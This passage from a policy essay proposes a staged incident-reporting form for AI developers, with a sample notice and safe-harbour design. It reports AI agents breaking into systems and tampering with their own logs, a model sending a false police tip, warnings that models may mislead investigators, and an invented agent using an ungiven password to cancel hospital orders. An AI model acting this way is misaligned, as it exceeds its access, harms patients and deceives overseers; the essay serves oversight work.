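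Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission asks relatively little about causes at first, while the frameworks from the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) seek detailed categories from the outset. The OECD's 29 criteria include whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people relied on it too much. CSET requests technical documents about the system and asks whether the harm can be remedied. These are good questions for a final report, but on the first day they would mostly produce blanks or guesses.

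The template also needs a direct question about whether the harm is continuing, since the date on which the system returned to normal covers this only indirectly. It links reports by number but needs a field for what has changed since the previous version.

If developers worry that even a short notice would distract people who are trying to stop an incident, they could assign it to someone outside the response team. DORA's first notification has only seven mandatory fields. AI can also speed up the investigation. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its logs in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had refused the job because the logs were full of attack commands, so the company switched to a freely downloadable model on its own computers. A developer that expects to meet a 24-hour deadline should set up such a model in advance.

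Early notices may also alarm the public or cast suspicion on the wrong company, as Hugging Face's account did with Modal. The first notice should therefore go to the regulator and to anyone who needs to act on it. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also favours getting timely, actionable information to "the right sets of actors". The regulator could publish a short summary after the day-15 update, or earlier if the public can act to avoid harm.

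Journalists and outside researchers cannot correct the notice during the two weeks it is confidential. Requiring the developer to show affected companies the passages about them could reduce this problem. Those companies are often best able to spot an error, as Modal was.

### Known, estimated and unknown

Labels let readers tell a confirmed fact from a guess. Sidhu and colleagues propose the three labels for dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage, but the labels could apply to every answer. An established classification of AI incidents already marks causes as "known" or "potential", though no one seems to have tested whether labels make reports more accurate.

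The form should have fields for both a confirmed minimum and a best estimate of each count, so that nobody has to enter a placeholder like the 500 that Change Healthcare reported.

A developer could protect itself by marking everything unknown. To prevent this, the form could require one sentence on what staff have checked so far and when they expect an answer. A regulator would have good reason to call the developer if the model's version number were marked "unknown", since the developer can look that up in a minute.

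### Fixed updates and prompt corrections

OpenAI's first notice promised more details once its investigation was complete but gave no date. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing pressure on the company. Helen Toner, CSET's executive director, said OpenAI should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. With a fixed date for the next update, people would have known when to expect answers, though they would not have received them any sooner.

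The Hugging Face changes are also a rough guide to when updates should be due. Nine came within 15 days of the original statement, and the other four within 36. Updates on days 15 and 45 would therefore leave enough time to establish most facts. These dates come from one incident with unusually large investigations, so a regulator should review them after the first few dozen reports.

The developer would file a day-3 update only if its first notice said that people might still be in danger or that it did not know whether they were. The update would cover only that question. By day 45, the developer should be able to give provisional causes, and on day 90 it would file a final report. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after it linked its agents to the break-in, so 90 days should be enough even for most complicated cases. A developer that still didn't know the cause by then would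 list the explanations it had ruled out and continue with updates every 45 days, so keeping an incident open would not exempt it from the final report.

Developers should correct errors without waiting for the next update. Cruise left a false account in place for a month, and NHTSA's current rule requires another report only when a company receives new information. An AI rule could avoid that gap by requiring a correction whenever staff learn that an answer is wrong or omits required information, even if someone at the company knew the truth from the start. Routine additions could wait for the next update, so developers wouldn't have to prepare a separate amendment for each new fact, as companies may have to under Item 1.05.

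### One number and every version

Sidhu and colleagues propose that the receiving body assign a number to the first report, timestamp each submission, and make the reports available in machine-readable form. Researchers could then compare versions field by field. NHTSA does something close to this for crashes, whereas HHS's database shows only the latest count.

Reports from different organisations about the same incident should share one number. The regulator could match them if the form asked for technical traces such as server names and accounts. If Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server by 16 July and reported it to an authority shared by both companies, the authority could have called OpenAI that day, four days before the companies made the connection themselves.

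Server names will not always identify an agent's developer. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to attribute agents to their developers, which would let a victim know whom to contact. But an agent trying to hide may not carry a truthful label, so a regulator would still need to compare evidence from both sides.

### Preserving the evidence

Amendments can only be as good as the surviving records. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning, records of the tools it used, and a log of changes to the system. Investigators may also need access to the model version involved in the incident. They would get sensitive records on request, while the notice would contain only redacted extracts.

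How long developers keep records matters because they sometimes discover incidents late. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Hoefer describes a test in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. If a 30-day limit had applied to the records of that test, they would have been gone before anyone knew to keep them.

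Six months would be a reasonable minimum for keeping logs from agents that can act on outside systems. That figure is a judgement, and keeping logs that long would raise storage costs and privacy risks. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. A developer could keep logs of ordinary conversations for a shorter time unless an incident occurs.

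When the trigger occurs, automatic deletion should stop for all related records. In the Hugging Face case, state attorneys general had to instruct OpenAI to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The logs should also be stored where the agents cannot edit them. OpenAI's agents tampered with some of their own records, and Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators.

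### A sample notice and amendment

In this invented example, a developer runs an agent that orders medicine for 11 hospitals. At 09:40 on 3 March 2027, an engineer notices that the agent has logged in to a supplier's system with a password nobody gave it. The table shows a first notice sent at 08:15 the next day and an amendment sent at 09:00 on 6 March.

| Field | First notice, version 1 | Amendment, version 2 |
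|---|---|---|
| Incident number | 2027-0041 | 2027-0041 |
| Staff became aware | 3 March, 09:40 (known) | No change |
| Incident began | 2 March (estimated) | 27 February, 22:10 (known) |
| Observed behaviour | Agent used a password it had not been given and cancelled orders (known) | No change |
| Model, version and tools | Model 4.1, ordering tool 2.3, web browser (known) | No change |
| Still happening? | No; agent stopped on 3 March at 10:05 (known) | **Correction:** a second copy ran until 5 March, 16:30; both now stopped (known) |
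| Suppliers affected | 1 confirmed (known); 1 in total (estimated) | 3 confirmed (known); 3 in total (estimated) |
| Orders cancelled | 14 confirmed (known); 40 in total (estimated) | 212 confirmed (known); 230 in total (estimated) |
| Injuries | Unknown; calling all 11 hospitals | None at 9 hospitals (known); 2 still to reply (unknown) |
| Cause | Unknown | Unknown; staff have ruled out a stolen employee account |
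| What others should do | Suppliers should change passwords stored in order notes | Hospitals should also check orders placed since 27 February |
| Logs | Preserved from 1 February (known) | Suppliers have also preserved theirs (known) |
| Next update | 6 March, because injuries are unknown | 9 March for the last 2 hospitals; full update on 18 March |

The first notice contains one serious error, because the engineer had stopped one copy of the agent and assumed it was the only one. A more careful answer would have been "one copy stopped; unknown whether others are running". Labels cannot prevent such a mistake, but version 2 makes it easy to see. The developer sent the correction 16.5 hours after stopping the second copy.

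The count of cancelled orders rose from 14 to 212, but the first figure was not an error, because the developer had labelled it as a confirmed minimum. The developer's estimate of 40 was much too low, but one poor estimate is understandable on the first day. If the developer's estimates were always too low, the regulator could use the news-and-noise test to adjust them and could ask the developer why.

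The notice does not identify the cause, which is fine on day three because the supplier can change its passwords and the hospitals can check their stocks without knowing why the agent behaved as it did.

### Safe harbours for honest errors

A developer that fills in the form candidly creates a dated record of what its engineers knew. Hoefer warns that such a record could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive not to report at all. They propose making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

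GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours for candid, early reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* earlier proposed protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, IAPS suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. This gives them something to lose if they stop reporting, but a small deposit would have little effect on a large developer.

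Safe harbours could excuse carelessness if they protected every mistake in a first notice. A narrower one could apply only when the developer:

- had checked the records reasonably available at the time;
- labelled its answers honestly;
- corrected any error within 24 hours of learning about it;
- preserved the logs.

The protection would cover penalties for the mistaken statement, but not the harm the model caused, a late notice, or the omission of a fact the developer already knew. The hypothetical developer above would qualify if it had made a reasonable search for other copies of its agent, but not if its own dashboard had shown the second copy running. Cruise would not have qualified, because its staff had the video. UnitedHealth could have been protected for naming the wrong attacker, which it described only as suspected. It would have lost that protection, though, by taking about a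 week to amend its filing after publicly naming another attacker.

In the loss model, halving a developer's loss from an early error makes it prefer to report a root cause about 14 days earlier. Real developers may respond less predictably, so a trial would help measure the effect. A regulator could introduce the protection for different developers at different times and compare each one's reports before and after. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the result would be suggestive at best.

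Lawyers may also advise against candour if the report can be used in court. An AI law could reduce this problem by preserving legal privilege, as CIRCIA does, while leaving the logs available to injured people who sue, so that a developer couldn't hide evidence by putting it in a report.

### One notice for several regimes

A new form would do harm if developers had to file it on top of the existing ones. In the first days of an incident, a company might have to notify California, New York, Illinois and the EU's AI Office. The three states define a reportable incident in the same way, but the EU has its own definition. A common notice sent to each of the right authorities within 24 hours would be early enough to meet every deadline that currently applies to general-purpose models. It would also contain most of the facts those authorities require at first.

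Regulators could keep their own thresholds. A developer would send one notice and tick the laws it believes apply. If it later found that an incident didn't qualify in the EU, it would change that answer without withdrawing its report to the states. California and New York can already accept a federal standard in place of their own rules, so a federal form may be the easiest route in the United States.

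A report that is confidential in one place may not be in another, so the developer should be able to attach sensitive technical details only for authorities that can protect them. Authorities would also have to agree on who contacts the developer, since a single notice saves little time if several of them then call separately with the same question.

### Measuring whether the rule works

A regulator could judge the system using four measures, each of which can mislead on its own.

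| Measure | What would be encouraging | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fields revised | Few answers marked "known" later change | Developers mark too much as unknown |
| Direction of revisions | Estimates turn out too high about as often as too low | One huge incident dominates the average |
| Time to correction | Developers correct errors within a day of learning about them | Developers record a later date of learning |
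| Incidents found by outsiders first | The share falls while outsiders keep looking | Outsiders lose access or stop looking |

For the first measure, filling in an unknown answer or raising a confirmed minimum should not count as an error. In the sample above, the only "known" answer that proved wrong was the claim that the incident had stopped. The regulator should also publish how often developers choose "unknown", so that a developer cannot earn a perfect score by leaving the form almost empty.

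A few dozen incidents would be enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. If 30 first notices contained ten "known" answers each and 15 of the 300 answers later proved wrong, the error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. The real uncertainty would be larger, because mistakes tend to occur together in the same incident.

Time to correction should be measured both from the mistaken statement and from when the organization learned of the mistake. By the first measure, the median for the five corrections in the Hugging Face accounts was seven days. The public record does not give enough dates to calculate the second, but the regulator could check it on a sample of incidents by comparing the reports with internal messages.

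Reports from outsiders can also help estimate how many incidents everyone has missed. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, outsiders find 20, and ten appear on both lists. Developers have reported half the incidents that outsiders found. If they also reported half of all incidents, the total would be about 80. The two lists contain 50 different incidents, so about 30 would be missing from both.

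This method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. AI incidents probably violate that assumption, because a dramatic break-in is easier for everyone to notice than a false form submitted to a government website. The true number of missing incidents would then be higher than 30.
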